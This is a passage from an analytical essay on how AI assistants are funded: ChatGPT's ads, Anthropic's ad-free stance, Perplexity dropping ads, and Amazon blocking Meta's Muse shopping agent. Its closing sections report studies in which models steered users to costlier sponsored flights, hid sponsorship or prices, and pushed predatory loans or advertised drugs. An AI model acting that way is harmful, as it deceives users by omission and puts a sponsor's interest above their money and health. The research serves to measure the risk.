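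Events since then partly support him. Bids now affect which ad appears, and advertisers can target custom audiences, groups they define in advance, often from their own customer lists. OpenAI advertising executive Asad Awan also says in the interview *OpenAI is Opening the Window on Its Ad Ambitions* that the company wants to make ads "very native", meaning that they would fit more closely into the conversation. Search Engine Journal points out that larger formats could draw attention away from the answer even if its wording stays the same.

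These changes all affect the ads, though, and OpenAI has kept repeating its promise about the answers in nearly the same words. Its promises still have gaps. OpenAI has said ads will always be labeled and separate from answers, but not that they will always appear below them. It has promised an ad-free plan, but *ChatGPT Shows Ads* notes that the company did not rule out ads on other paid plans.

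The technical separation between ads and answers is a safeguard against advertisers buying more favorable answers. The ad services run on their own models and code, and ChatGPT has no access to the ad beneath its reply unless the user chooses to share it. But the ad system does receive information from the conversation, and OpenAI trains the answering model. If OpenAI found that answers mentioning more products led to more clicks, it could train the model to write such answers without any advertiser's involvement. That would break its promise not to let ads influence answers, but the technical separation wouldn't prevent it.

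Outsiders can only partly check whether ads are kept apart from answers. Users can see the labels on ads, and Lurie and her colleagues confirmed that the ads they collected were clearly separate from the text of the answers. DoubleVerify and IAS, two companies that check where ads appear, are developing pilots with OpenAI, but their job is to tell advertisers whether a conversation is suitable for a brand. OpenAI reviews the ads itself, mostly with automated systems, and names no outside auditor for the answers in its principles.

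Researchers could ask the same questions from free accounts with and without ads and compare the replies. A consistent difference would be strong evidence of a breach. Finding no difference would be weaker evidence of independence, because if OpenAI had trained a model with ad revenue in mind and both accounts used it, both would show the same bias. Detecting that bias would require access to OpenAI's training records and internal experiments. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, can demand company documents when it investigates deceptive claims, but users and academic researchers cannot.

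## The case for charging users instead

If an assistant carries no ads, nobody has to check whether ads are influencing its answers. Anthropic chose this ad-free approach for Claude in February 2026, the month OpenAI began testing ads. It promised in *Claude is a space to think* that users would see no sponsored links beside their conversations, advertisers would not influence Claude's responses, and the responses would contain no product placements users hadn't asked for. Anthropic earns its money from business contracts and paid subscriptions.

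### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's first reason is that people reveal far more in an open-ended conversation with an assistant than in the few words they type into a search engine. Search users also expect a mixture of paid and unpaid results. Anthropic analysed conversations with Claude and found that "an appreciable portion" were sensitive or deeply personal, though it gave no figure. Many others involved long, difficult work such as programming, where an ad would be out of place.

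This is a better argument for keeping ads out of some conversations than for banning them everywhere. OpenAI already tries to keep them out of conversations about grief and serious financial hardship. But software has to scan a conversation to classify it as too personal for an ad, and the classification will sometimes be wrong.

Anthropic also gives the example of a user who mentions having trouble sleeping. An assistant with no ads would look into the user's stress, habits and bedroom. One that depends on ads would also consider, in Anthropic's words, "whether the conversation presents an opportunity to make a transaction". That description fits commissions at least as well as ads, because commissions give an operator a reason to answer a question about back pain by recommending a mattress.

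Anthropic also objects to ads that stay separate from the answer, because they reward a company for keeping people in the app and bringing them back, when the most useful conversation may be a short one. Charging advertisers by the click still leaves some of this incentive, since more conversations mean more chances of a click. Subscriptions create a milder version of it, because people cancel services they rarely use. The operator therefore wants users to return, although it saves on computing when their visits are short.

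Anthropic also argues that training a model in a business that depends on ads could have unexpected results, because researchers don't fully understand how the goals a company sets for a model turn into behaviour. It accepts that ads users choose to see might avoid some of these problems. But it expects ads to spread once a company's revenue targets depend on them, and the changes to OpenAI's programme since February give that prediction some support.

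Anthropic goes too far when it claims that Claude's "only incentive is to give a helpful answer" to someone researching running shoes or mortgages. Businesses pay Anthropic according to how much they use its models, so longer replies bring in more money. Free users bring in nothing until they upgrade, which gives the company a reason to make the free version slightly unsatisfying. But neither incentive gives Anthropic a reason to favour one brand of running shoe over another, which for shopping advice is an advantage over both ads and unequal commissions.

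### Purchases the user asks for

Anthropic's policy allows Claude to help users shop. The company said in February that it was particularly interested in agentic commerce, in which Claude handles a purchase or booking "end to end", and that it would keep building features for finding, comparing and buying products. Under the policy, the user, not an advertiser, must start any dealings with another company.

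Anthropic didn't mention commissions. An equal commission of the kind Altman proposed could be consistent with the wording of the February promise, because a fee from a hotel that the user asked Claude to book is neither a sponsored link nor a product placement the user didn't ask for. But it would give Claude's maker a financial interest in the booking, which is hard to reconcile with having no incentive except to help.

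Anthropic has since closed part of this gap. Claude can connect to outside services such as Booking.com and TripAdvisor, and when both could help with a trip, it shows both and lets the user pick. According to Anthropic's *How Claude suggests connected apps*, the company takes no payment for recommending an app, doesn't sell places in the ranking, and doesn't let Claude complete transactions on its own. This rules out a fee for the recommendation but doesn't expressly rule out a fee on a booking the user has approved, although a company that charged the second fee would have trouble explaining how it differs from the first.

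Anthropic also earns money from shopping by selling its models to retailers. In September 2026 it released a blueprint, described in *Building commerce agents with Claude*, that retailers can use to build shopping agents for their own sites and apps. A customer might ask for a tent, sleeping bag and stove for a weekend with two children, and the agent would search the retailer's catalogue. The retailer handles the payment, and Anthropic's *Claude for commerce* describes Claude as "not a storefront or checkout".

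The shop pays for the computing whether or not the customer buys the tent, so Anthropic needs no commission. But the agent works for the shop, which can adapt it to its catalogue, policies and brand, and the customer has no reason to expect it to mention a cheaper tent elsewhere. Anthropic's promise of independent answers covers conversations with its own assistant, and shoppers may not realise that the shop's agent runs on the same model under different instructions.

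### Whether the policy will last

Anthropic has kept to the policy so far. In April 2026 it repeated in *New connectors in Claude for everyday life* that Claude "is ad-free and will stay that way". Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, found no ad-supported plan or sponsored answers in the company's October filing to sell shares to the public. In November, Programmatic Spain's *Anthropic mantiene su rechazo a la publicidad* (in Spanish) reported that the company still ruled out ads in Claude, although advertisers were increasingly interested in its users.

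Programmatic Spain also says the share sale and Anthropic's spending commitments could test the policy. Anthropic owes Amazon, Google and Microsoft at least $269 billion for computing. It left room for a change in its February statement, promising to be transparent about its reasons "should we need to revisit this approach".

New shareholders couldn't easily force that change. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so the law requires it to balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the founders will hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters, and trustees with no financial stake can elect most of the directors. None of this forbids advertising, though, and the founders could decide, as OpenAI's leaders did, that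 ads would let more people use the product. The policy depends mostly on whether the founders still want it and whether the business can afford it.

Anthropic can probably do without advertising for now. Its revenue reached $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, and Rijo reports an operating profit of $974 million, the only quarterly profit among the results Anthropic disclosed. However, AFP's *Many AI companies will adopt advertising says ad chief* (2026) reports that the head of Criteo, an advertising company that would benefit from more ads on AI platforms, predicts that many of these platforms will eventually adopt them.

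### Perplexity gives up ads

Perplexity, the AI search company that dropped its ads, had begun testing them in 2024. One format was a sponsored question that users could choose to ask. Perplexity labelled the question as sponsored and generated the response with its own technology, so the brand couldn't edit the answer. According to TechRound, the company's reason for running ads was that subscriptions didn't bring in enough to fund its plan to share revenue with publishers.

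Perplexity stopped accepting new advertisers in October 2025 and told reporters in February 2026 that it was moving away from ads. An executive said the ads had made users question every answer, according to The Decoder's *Perplexity pulls advertising from its search engine, calling itself an "accuracy business"*. If so, labeling ads and barring advertisers from writing the answers weren't enough to preserve trust, which is also a problem for OpenAI's approach.

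The evidence for this is thin, since Perplexity published no measurements with the remark. EMARKETER, a market research firm, cites an Ipsos survey in which 63 per cent of American adults said ads in AI search results made them trust the results less, while under a quarter said the opposite. But people often keep using things they say they distrust, and ChatGPT's free tier kept growing quickly while OpenAI was expanding its ads.

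Perplexity also had a commercial reason to stop selling ads. EMARKETER reports that the company was struggling to make money from AI search when it turned new advertisers away. A company can give up ads that earn little much more easily than ads that pay for its free tier, so Perplexity's retreat is weaker evidence of what OpenAI could afford to do. A Perplexity executive declined to rule out a return to ads, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Perplexity Rolls Back AI Ads to Prioritize User Experience*.

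Perplexity now concentrates on subscriptions costing $20 to $200 a month, and its intended customers include doctors and chief executives. It is keeping a free tier and plans to fund it through partnerships with device makers, according to The Deep View's *Perplexity shuns ads for enterprises, devices* (2026). Buyers of those devices would presumably pay part of the free tier's cost in the purchase price.

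### Altman's reply

Anthropic publicised its policy with a Super Bowl campaign mocking ads in AI conversations. Altman called the campaign funny but "clearly dishonest", because OpenAI had promised not to run the kind of ads the campaign showed. He also attacked the policy itself, writing in a post that Fortune (2026) quotes that "Anthropic serves an expensive product to rich people", whereas OpenAI wanted to bring AI to billions who can't pay for subscriptions.

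The remark about price is unfair. Claude also has a free tier, and its paid plans cost about the same as ChatGPT's. *Sam Altman got exceptionally testy over Claude Super Bowl ads* lists them at the time as $17, $100 and $200 a month, against $8, $20 and $200 for ChatGPT. The one large difference was the $8 plan, which carries ads. Anthropic has said it may consider cheaper plans and regional prices. It also gives nonprofits a discount and has brought AI tools and training to teachers in more than 60 countries, but those programmes don't reach everyone who can't afford $17 a month.

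Altman's point about scale is harder to answer. He said that more people used ChatGPT for free in Texas than used Claude at all in the United States, according to Tom's Guide's *'So clearly dishonest'*. EMARKETER's *Anthropic files to go public, testing investor appetite for enterprise AI* forecasts that 5.4 per cent of American internet users will use Claude weekly in 2026 and 30 per cent will use ChatGPT. It also says that companies provide about 80 per cent of Anthropic's business. Anthropic has therefore shown that a company with many business customers can support a fairly small free tier without ads, but not that subscriptions can support a billion free users.

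At $5 to $6.50 a year each, ChatGPT's 1.1 billion free users would cost $1.4 billion to $1.8 billion a quarter. Adding that to Anthropic's costs would have turned its $974 million operating profit into a loss.

### How paying customers support a free tier

Suppose 8 per cent of an assistant's users pay $20 a month and the rest pay nothing. For every 100 users, the operator then collects $1,920 a year, or $19.20 per user, which has to cover the costs of all 100. Computing for the 92 who don't pay would cost between $460 and $598 a year, based on the estimated cost of serving ChatGPT's free users.

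The result depends heavily on the subscription price. The table shows the result at three ChatGPT prices (Plus in the United States, Go in the United States and Go in India), with 8 per cent of users paying in each case.

| Monthly price | Yearly revenue per user overall | Share of revenue spent on free users' computing |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | $19.20 | 24–31% |
| $8 | $7.68 | 60–78% |
| $4.40 | $4.22 | 109–142% |

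The operator also has to pay for the computing that subscribers use. OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion on serving paying users in 2025, or about $129 for each of its 35 million subscribers. The true figure is probably lower because some of the money would have gone on business customers. If the eight subscribers in the $20 example cost $129 each, the operator has roughly $290 to $430 left per 100 users for training, salaries and everything else.

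A free shopping agent could use up all of that. If each of the 92 free users ran one shopping session a week, the extra computing would cost $124 a year at 2.6 cents a session, or $1,052 at 22 cents. The operator could afford only the lower amount.

Business customers can make up the difference. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that 11,900 of Anthropic's customers pay more than $100,000. At ChatGPT's estimated cost, $100,000 would cover a year's computing for at least 15,000 free users, although much of it has to pay for the customer's own use first. Free users' computing also has to compete with research, lower prices and profit for what remains. A company without ads or commissions only loses money on free users who never upgrade, so it has a reason to limit the free tier whenever computing is scarce.

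### What free users lose

The operator can limit how many messages free users send and how long their uploaded documents can be, or give them a smaller model that costs less to run. Anthropic says it invests in its smaller models so that the free version of Claude stays "at the frontier of intelligence". Falling costs help, but as long as the company sells a stronger model to subscribers, free users don't get its best one.

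People notice when they run out of messages, but they are less likely to notice a weaker model's mistake, just as the traveller in Altman's example never sees the better hotel. If a smaller model misreads a blood test or overlooks a cheaper flight, the user is worse off even though nobody paid to influence the answer. An ad-free assistant is better for that person only if refusing sponsors prevents more harm than the weaker model causes.

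Free users may also have to wait for agents that can act for them. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet only for Pro subscribers, so the people with the least money to spare couldn't use it to find lower prices and buy at them.

Paying users still face usage limits, because a flat fee has to cover whatever the subscriber uses. Anthropic sold its Max plan as offering "5x or 20x more usage", and an American judge has allowed key claims over that description to proceed while dismissing others (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic must face Claude Max ad claims, report says*).

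ChatGPT's free users can at least accept ads in exchange for looser limits, but Claude's free users who reach their limit can only wait or pay.

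## Why Amazon and other sellers turn agents away

An operator can charge its users without any shop's permission, but it can't collect a commission from a shop that refuses to sell to its agent. Amazon, which runs the world's largest online shop, tries to keep outside shopping agents off its site. It blocked Meta's Muse on 20 September 2026, twelve days after Muse launched.

### How Amazon blocked Muse

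Amazon asked Meta to leave its store out of Muse, and Meta declined, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026). Amazon then complained that Muse had started entering the store, capturing customers' login details and shopping there without revealing that it was an AI agent or that it belonged to Meta. Amazon said it blocked Muse for reasons of security, privacy and transparency, as Bishop (2026) reported in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*.

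Amazon showed a pop-up to customers who tried to use Muse on its site, telling them that the AI wasn't authorised to access it. According to Herrera (2026), in *Amazon CEO says shopping agents like Meta's Muse 'not great'*, Amazon also said that Muse's access would violate the conditions of use its customers had accepted.

Meta had tried to address worries about passwords when it introduced Muse. It said the agent runs on a secure virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, in Meta's cloud, and that users' login details are stored separately, where the AI model can't access them. TechSpot finds that this partly contradicts Amazon's complaint, but both accounts could be true. Meta still holds the passwords even if the model can't access them, so a break-in at Meta could expose many Amazon accounts.

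A month later Zuckerberg sounded conciliatory. He said that "not everyone wants to be an early adopter" and that Meta would work with companies on terms that made sense for them.

### Amazon's stated reasons

Amazon has said publicly that apps that buy things for customers should operate openly and respect a business's decision about whether to take part.

The demand for openness is easy to defend, because a shop that can tell an agent from a person can trace a bad order to the company responsible and block a faulty agent without blocking human customers. Amazon had also made this complaint before Muse existed. In the letter *Demand to Cease and Desist* (2025), Amazon's lawyer, Kaba, accused Perplexity of refusing to operate transparently when its agents shopped on Amazon. But Amazon had asked Meta to drop the store entirely, so Muse probably couldn't have gained access just by identifying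 itself.

Amazon and Perplexity mainly disagree about who decides whether an agent may shop. In a statement quoted in PYMNTS's *Amazon and Perplexity Clash Over Use of Third-Party AI Shopping Agents*, Amazon compares agents to food delivery apps, which work with restaurants that have agreed to take part. Perplexity argues that people have a right to use whatever AI they want. On that view, Muse is more like a friend who takes someone's list to the shop, and the shop has no right to ask who sent them.

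The friend, however, doesn't shop for millions of people or ask the shop for a commission. Zuckerberg plans for Muse to do both, which makes it look more like a delivery app, and delivery apps need contracts. Commissions therefore weaken the claim that an agent is only its user's tool. An agent funded only by subscriptions would have a better case for being let in.

Amazon has also argued that agents give customers a worse experience. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors in October that few customers did much shopping through outside agents because the experience was "still not great, nor more convenient than coming to a retailer directly". He is probably right that few did. Zuckerberg had said a week earlier that more than 10 million people had set up Muse and that over a quarter of its users shopped with it. That suggests around 2.5 million shoppers, a very small number by Amazon's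 standards.

A poor shopping experience isn't a good reason to block an agent, since customers who find it clumsy can stop using it. A block most affects the customers who like the agent.

Amazon has raised privacy concerns about a shopping tool before. In 2020 it warned customers about browser extensions that collected personal shopping data without their knowledge or consent. The warning concerned Honey, a money-saving extension with 17 million users. Fortune (2020) noted that Honey could make shoppers less inclined to follow Amazon's suggestions, which didn't always lead to the cheapest product. Amazon's privacy concerns may have been sincere in both cases, but they also served its commercial interests.

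Three days after blocking Muse, Amazon announced a plugin for Anthropic's Claude. The plugin lets the independent merchants on Amazon's site bring their Amazon data into Claude, as Westmoreland (2026) explains in *Amazon gives sellers an even smarter Seller Assistant and a new plugin*. Amazon was willing to connect its business to this outside AI system on its own terms. It built the connection itself, and a merchant checking stock levels in Claude doesn't skip any ads aimed at shoppers.

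### The ads an agent skips

When someone searches Amazon for a cabin suitcase, some listings appear near the top because brands have paid for them. Advertising that a shop sells on its own pages is called retail media. Amazon's advertising business brings in $68.6 billion a year, nearly 10 per cent of its revenue, according to *Meta and Amazon discuss ending Muse shopping bot blockade* (Herrera, 2026). *Amazon and Meta negotiate unblocking of the Muse AI agent* (Radar Digital, 2026) gives a newer figure of $78 billion for the last 12 reported months.

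The 10 per cent share understates what ads are worth to the shop. Amazon's total revenue includes its large cloud computing business, and much of its revenue from selling goods goes to suppliers, while an ad on a page it would show anyway costs it comparatively little.

An agent could go directly to the right suitcase without anyone looking at the sponsored ones. During its court fight with Amazon, Perplexity said in a statement quoted by RetailWire that agents "don't have eyeballs to see the pervasive advertising" and that the shop can't persuade them to buy extras. Perplexity has an interest in saying so. Better evidence that ads matter to Amazon comes from Herrera's sources, who know about its later talks with Meta and say that advertising and search results are two of the major points under negotiation.

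Suppose a shop sells the $120 suitcase and keeps $6 after paying the supplier, the courier and its own staff. If it also earns an average of $6 from ads for every order a person places, it would make $12. If an agent bought the suitcase, the shop would make only the $6 from the sale, or $3.60 if the agent's operator also took a 2 per cent commission.

Now suppose 100 people want to buy the suitcase through an agent. If the shop blocks the agent, some will buy it on the shop's site themselves, and the rest will go elsewhere. The table compares this shop with one that earns the same retail margin but sells no ads.

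| | Shop that sells ads | Shop that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings from 100 orders placed by people | $1,200 | $600 |
| Earnings from 100 agent orders, no commission | $600 | $600 |
| Earnings from 100 agent orders, 2% commission | $360 | $360 |
| When blocking pays, if there is no commission | More than 50 of the 100 come back | Never |
| When blocking pays, if there is a 2% commission | More than 30 come back | More than 60 come back |

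The even split between margin and ads is invented, but the pattern holds for other numbers. A shop with ads has more to lose from each agent order, so it needs a larger share of those orders to be incremental sales, meaning sales it would lose by blocking agents. Amazon can also expect many of the customers it turns away to come back, because they already have accounts and are used to buying there, whereas a little-known luggage shop might lose them for good.

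Even a free agent can therefore cost Amazon money. Amazon can't have been paying Zuckerberg's planned fee in September, because it had no agreement with Meta. But it had reason to think ahead, because a shop will find it harder to refuse the fee once its customers are used to ordering through Muse.

So far agents have done little visible damage to Amazon's ad business. Advertising revenue grew 11 per cent in the third quarter, less than analysts had forecast, but Jassy said outside agents didn't cause the shortfall. This is believable, because Muse came out about three weeks before the quarter ended and Amazon blocked it for the last ten days of the quarter.

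Amazon is more likely to be worried about the next few years. Herrera cites a 2025 Morgan Stanley forecast that agents will account for 10 to 20 per cent of American online shopping by 2030. If Amazon lost the same share of its $78 billion, that would be $7.8 billion to $15.6 billion a year. The real loss would probably be smaller, since some of Amazon's ads run outside the shop, such as on Prime Video, and some of the agents could be Amazon's own.

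### Customers, returns and fraud

Amazon's executives also fear that agents will weaken the company's relationship with its customers, according to Herrera. Someone who shops on the site may notice something else they need, read reviews or join Prime. A customer who tells Muse to order more coffee filters does none of this and may not care which shop sends them. Next time, Muse could buy the filters from Walmart without the customer having to open a new account or type in an address.

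The agent's operator, instead of the shop, would learn what people looked at and what they rejected. Amazon was already guarding its data before Muse appeared. In August 2025 it told bots from Meta, Google, Huawei and Mistral to stay off its site. An analyst quoted in Modern Retail's *Amazon quietly blocks AI bots from Meta, Google, Huawei and more* (2025) thought Amazon was trying to stop AI companies from training their models on its data.

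This is a good reason for Amazon to want agents kept out, but not much of a reason for customers to want the same. The shops most at risk are those that people return to out of habit. A shop that people return to because it is cheap and reliable should keep much of its business when agents choose where to buy.

Shops have a stronger complaint about mistakes. If an agent orders the wrong size suitcase, the shop pays to process the return, although the agent's operator made the error. At 2 per cent, Meta would lose a $2.40 commission, while the shop might spend several times as much on collecting, checking and repacking the suitcase.

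Fraud raises a similar problem. When a cardholder tells their bank that they never approved an online purchase, the bank can reverse the payment, and the shop often loses both the money and the goods. To prevent this, shops look for signs that a buyer isn't who they claim to be, such as an unfamiliar device or location. An agent that runs in Meta's cloud hides many of those signs, so an honest customer's order can look much like a thief's. It is also unclear who should pay when the customer authorised the agent but it misunderstood what they wanted.

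Agents can reduce these risks by identifying themselves and passing on proof that the user approved the purchase, and a contract can settle who pays for errors. The risks therefore give a shop good reason to insist on conditions, but less reason to refuse agents altogether.

### Amazon's own shopping agents

Amazon is building its own agents. It started with a shopping chatbot called Rufus and now promotes Alexa for Shopping. More than 400 million customers used Alexa for Shopping in the 12 months to October, according to *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse* (Constantin, 2026). American customers can ask it to edit shopping lists and gift registries, change delivery instructions, explain a charge or pause a recurring order.

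Jassy expects to work with outside agents too, but believes Alexa for Shopping will be "the primary shopping agent customers use to shop Amazon". He argues that it already has a customer's purchase history, address and payment details. That advantage lasts only while outside agents can't use the same information, so blocking them helps protect it.

He also said that American customers who use the assistant spend 50 per cent more per order than those who don't. People may be more likely to ask for help when they are planning a large purchase, so this doesn't show that the assistant makes them spend more. But if the assistant causes even part of the difference, Amazon gains when a customer uses Alexa instead of Muse. Amazon also decides what Alexa recommends and whether to show ads alongside.

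Customers can use Muse to compare Amazon with other shops, whereas Alexa for Shopping is there to help them buy from Amazon. Amazon has no commercial reason to let Alexa point out that Best Buy has the same headphones for $20 less.

However, Amazon has its own agent, Buy for Me, which buys products from other companies' websites without the customer leaving Amazon's app, according to PPC Land's *Amazon demands Perplexity stop AI shopping in Comet browser dispute*. By Amazon's own principle, those companies should be free to refuse, and eBay has done so.

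### eBay's rule

On 20 January 2026 eBay published a new user agreement, which took effect for existing users a month later. It added shopping agents to a long-standing ban on robots and data-gathering tools. According to PYMNTS's *eBay Blocks Use of AI ‘Buy-For-Me’ Agents*, the ban now covers "buy-for-me agents, LLM-driven bots" (those run by large language models) and any system that tries to place orders from start to finish without human review. The new wording names no companies, but its description fits both Amazon's Buy for Me and Perplexity's agent. EcommerceBytes' *eBay Bans AI Shopping Agents, Updates Arbitration Provision* reports that eBay had put such agents on its list of unwelcome bots the previous autumn and had named companies including Perplexity.

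Agents may still use the site with eBay's permission, although many headlines called the rule a ban. eMarketer's *Ebay joins Amazon in tightening control over AI shopping agents* presumes that the rule exempts ChatGPT, because eBay helped OpenAI test Operator, an earlier shopping agent. Under the clause about human review, a user who approves a purchase in ChatGPT Wallet has arguably reviewed the order. But the rule lists buy-for-me agents separately, and eBay could say that they need permission even when the user approves every purchase.

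eBay is clearer than Amazon was about what it forbids. The Amazon terms quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Amazon blocks Perplexity from sending its AI agents to purchase goods* (2025) prohibited data mining, robots and similar "data gathering and extraction tools". That language seems to have bots that copy a catalogue in mind, and it fits an agent buying one suitcase less well.

Advertising explains eBay's rule less well than it explains Amazon's. eBay sells ads, but it also charges merchants a fee on each sale, which it can collect whether a person or an agent places the order. CX Network's *eBay puts third-party AI agents on watchlist* describes the rule's aim as protecting human buyers' experience and stopping uncontrolled bots from hurting revenue. Requiring permission also lets eBay bargain with any company that wants its agent let in.

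### Why some sellers cooperate

Shopify, Walmart and Best Buy have welcomed Muse. Etsy and Walmart were also among the merchants in OpenAI's Instant Checkout. These companies have different reasons to cooperate.

Shopify's case is the simplest. It provides the software for other people's online shops and earns more when those shops sell more. It doesn't depend on shoppers scrolling past sponsored listings in one big store. Many of its merchants are small and have to pay to attract customers, so an agent that finds them a buyer may be cheaper than an ad. These merchants resemble the sellers in the right-hand column of the table, and few of their customers would come back if the merchants turned the agent away.

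Etsy is a marketplace that sells ads, but many of its goods are handmade or unusual, so a shopper may not know what to search for. An agent that can turn "something for my sister, who keeps bees" into a list of gifts could bring Etsy sales it would otherwise miss.

Walmart and Best Buy complicate the theory that advertising alone decides whether a seller admits agents, because both sell ads on their sites. But ads make up a much smaller part of Walmart's revenue than of Amazon's, so Walmart has less to lose from each order placed through an agent. Both companies also compete with Amazon. While Amazon keeps Muse out, someone who asks Muse for headphones will be offered them by Amazon's rivals, who could win sales that Amazon would otherwise have made.

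Amazon's refusal therefore makes cooperation more valuable for everyone else. Refusing also costs Amazon more as Muse spreads. If only a few people use agents and most of them will still visit Amazon themselves, blocking the agents loses Amazon few sales. If people come to rely on agents for most of their shopping, fewer will visit a shop that their agent can't use, and the number who come back could fall below 50 in 100, the break-even point for blocking in the example.

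### What Amazon wants in return

Herrera reports that Amazon and Meta had met several times by late November to discuss letting Muse into Amazon's store, though it was unclear whether they would agree. Besides ads, Amazon was worried about the quality of the product results Muse would show. The companies also had to settle how Muse would connect to the store, and both chief executives would probably have to approve any deal.

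Jassy said that month that Amazon hadn't ruled out outside agents but that they would have to offer a "fair exchange of value", which he didn't define. In the example, suppose 80 of the 100 customers would come back if the shop blocked the agent. The shop would earn $960 by blocking the agent and $600 by letting it in for free. To make up the difference, Meta would have to pay the shop $3.60 an order, or 3 per cent of the price. A shop in that position would expect payment from Meta, so it wouldn't agree to a commission of any size.

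Meta could offer something other than money. It could show Amazon's sponsored products in Muse, which would replace some of the lost advertising but also bring paid placement into the agent's recommendations. It could send shoppers to finish their orders on Amazon's site, where they would see ads again, but this would remove some of the convenience that makes people want an agent. Or it could waive its fee and earn nothing on orders from the largest online shop.

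## Whether advertising makes answers worse

If Meta agreed to show Amazon's sponsored products in Muse, sellers' money would help decide what the agent recommended. Sergey Brin and Larry Page raised a similar concern in 1998, two years before Google began selling ads. In *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*, their paper describing Google, they predicted that search engines funded by advertising would be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers". They reasoned, much as Altman later argued to Cowen, that people who get better results need fewer ads. They also thought even experts would have trouble detecting the bias.

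Search results do seem to have got worse since, though it isn't clear that ads are to blame. CIPPIC, a Canadian technology law clinic, cites a study that followed searches for product reviews over time and found that search engines had trouble with pages written mainly to rank well. CIPPIC treats this as a problem of systems that run on advertising. But those pages reach the top of the unpaid results, and review sites commonly earn affiliate commissions, so the study is evidence against commissions at least as much as against ads. An ad-free assistant that searches the web would read the same pages.

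### Four ways ads could do harm

"Ads make answers worse" can mean several different things, and OpenAI's format deals with some of them much better than others.

| Possible harm | Example | What OpenAI's format and promises do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Paid content inside the answer | Advice on packing light praises a brand of suitcase because its maker paid | The separate box rules this out for ads that OpenAI sells |
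| Paid ranking of options | A suitcase moves from fourth place to first because its maker bid more | OpenAI promises not to do this, but users can't check by looking at the list |
| Training or product choices that favour selling | Asked about a broken zip, the model suggests new suitcases instead of a repair | OpenAI's promise forbids this, but the format doesn't prevent it |
| Ads that distract or mislead beside an unchanged answer | The answer is sound, but the user clicks on a worse suitcase below it | The format allows this |

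The Reuters Institute's *Advertising was always going to come for AI chatbots* places ad formats on a spectrum from obvious to hidden, with OpenAI's at the obvious end. The spectrum describes what users can see, but a ranking or training decision can be hidden from them even when every ad is labelled.

Researchers can test for paid content and paid ranking by giving a model a sponsor and reading its replies. Most experiments so far do this with laboratory prompts instead of testing ChatGPT as the public uses it.

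### Models with a sponsor to favour

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, set up a travel assistant whose operator earned extra commission on flights with a few airlines. The system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) encouraged the model to favour those airlines but didn't order it to. When a user asked for a flight, the model could recommend a sponsored one or an unsponsored one at little more than half the price. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning mode and type of user. They picked the sponsoring airlines at random each time so that a model's existing bias for or against an airline wouldn't affect the result.

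Of the 23 models, 18 recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83 per cent of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50 per cent, Gemini 3 Pro in 37 per cent and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28 per cent. On average, the models recommended the more expensive flight more often to users who seemed well off (64 per cent) than to users who seemed poor (49 per cent).

In a second test, the user asked to book a flight with a particular airline that wasn't a sponsor. GPT-5.1 brought up a sponsored alternative 88 per cent of the time. When models did this, they didn't mention the sponsorship in 65 per cent of cases on average, and left out the price in 21 per cent. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about fares, flight times or stopovers. The models misled users by leaving out information, which a user would find harder to notice than an error.

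A third set of tests covered services that the user didn't need or that could do harm. Every model tried to solve a maths problem when asked, but Gemini 3 Pro also recommended a sponsored study service 31 per cent of the time. When a user needed money and the sponsor was a predatory lender, GPT-5.1 recommended its loan in 71 per cent of trials.

These tests used laboratory prompts, so they don't show that ChatGPT favours advertisers. OpenAI doesn't tell the answering model who is paying. The results do show that an operator could easily break answer independence, because a mild suggestion in the prompt was enough for most models. The sponsor in these tests paid by commission, so the results raise as much concern about unequal commissions as about ads.

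Telling the model to put customers first was an unreliable safeguard. Many models then recommended the sponsored flight less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini usually recommended it more, and often did so in over 90 per cent of trials. Newer models won't necessarily do better. Larger models treated users better in the Claude and Gemini families and slightly better in the GPT family, but worse in the Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama families.

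*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments on ten models that anyone can download and two older OpenAI models, with 100 trials per model in each experiment. The downloadable models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9 per cent of the time, with individual models ranging from 17 to 81 per cent. The main finding therefore held up on a mostly different set of models, but the measured rate depended heavily on how the replies were classified. The researchers used another language model to classify them, and three different classifiers put the sponsored rate for the same replies at 47, 65 and 71 per cent.

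Maier and colleagues also tried adding a sentence to the user's request. When the user asked for a neutral comparison table and then the cheapest acceptable flight, the rate fell from 46.9 to 1.0 per cent for the downloadable models and from 53 per cent to zero for the two OpenAI models. The paper's title credits the table, but the user also asked the model to choose by price, which nearly guarantees this result when the sponsored flight costs twice as much. Choosing by price would help less with a hotel or a mattress, where the cheapest acceptable option may not be the best. Asking the model to disregard any instruction to favour sponsors worked almost as well (3.7 per cent), but users would have to suspect a sponsor before they thought to ask.

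Their most alarming result concerns payday lenders, which offer small, very expensive loans until the borrower's next wages. The researchers recorded both OpenAI models as promoting such a lender to a user in financial distress in all 200 trials. But they counted any reply containing certain names or phrases, including "payday loan", so a warning against such loans would also have counted. After reading 30 replies, they put this error below 2 per cent. That sample is too small to support the estimate, because even if none of the 30 was a warning, the true rate could be nearly 10 per cent. Most of the replies were probably still promotions.

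### Ads in what the model reads

An ad can affect a model's answers even if the model isn't told to favour the sponsor. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) reports on a study from the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York. The researchers gave 12 models 33 clinical cases written by physicians, either alone or directly after a real, clearly labelled drug ad. The patient's details and the possible treatments were the same in both versions.

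Across 258,559 responses, the ad raised the share that chose the advertised drug from 35 to 47.6 per cent. In four cases, models went from never choosing the drug to always choosing it. Only 29.9 per cent of the free-text replies in a subset the researchers examined mentioned the ad.

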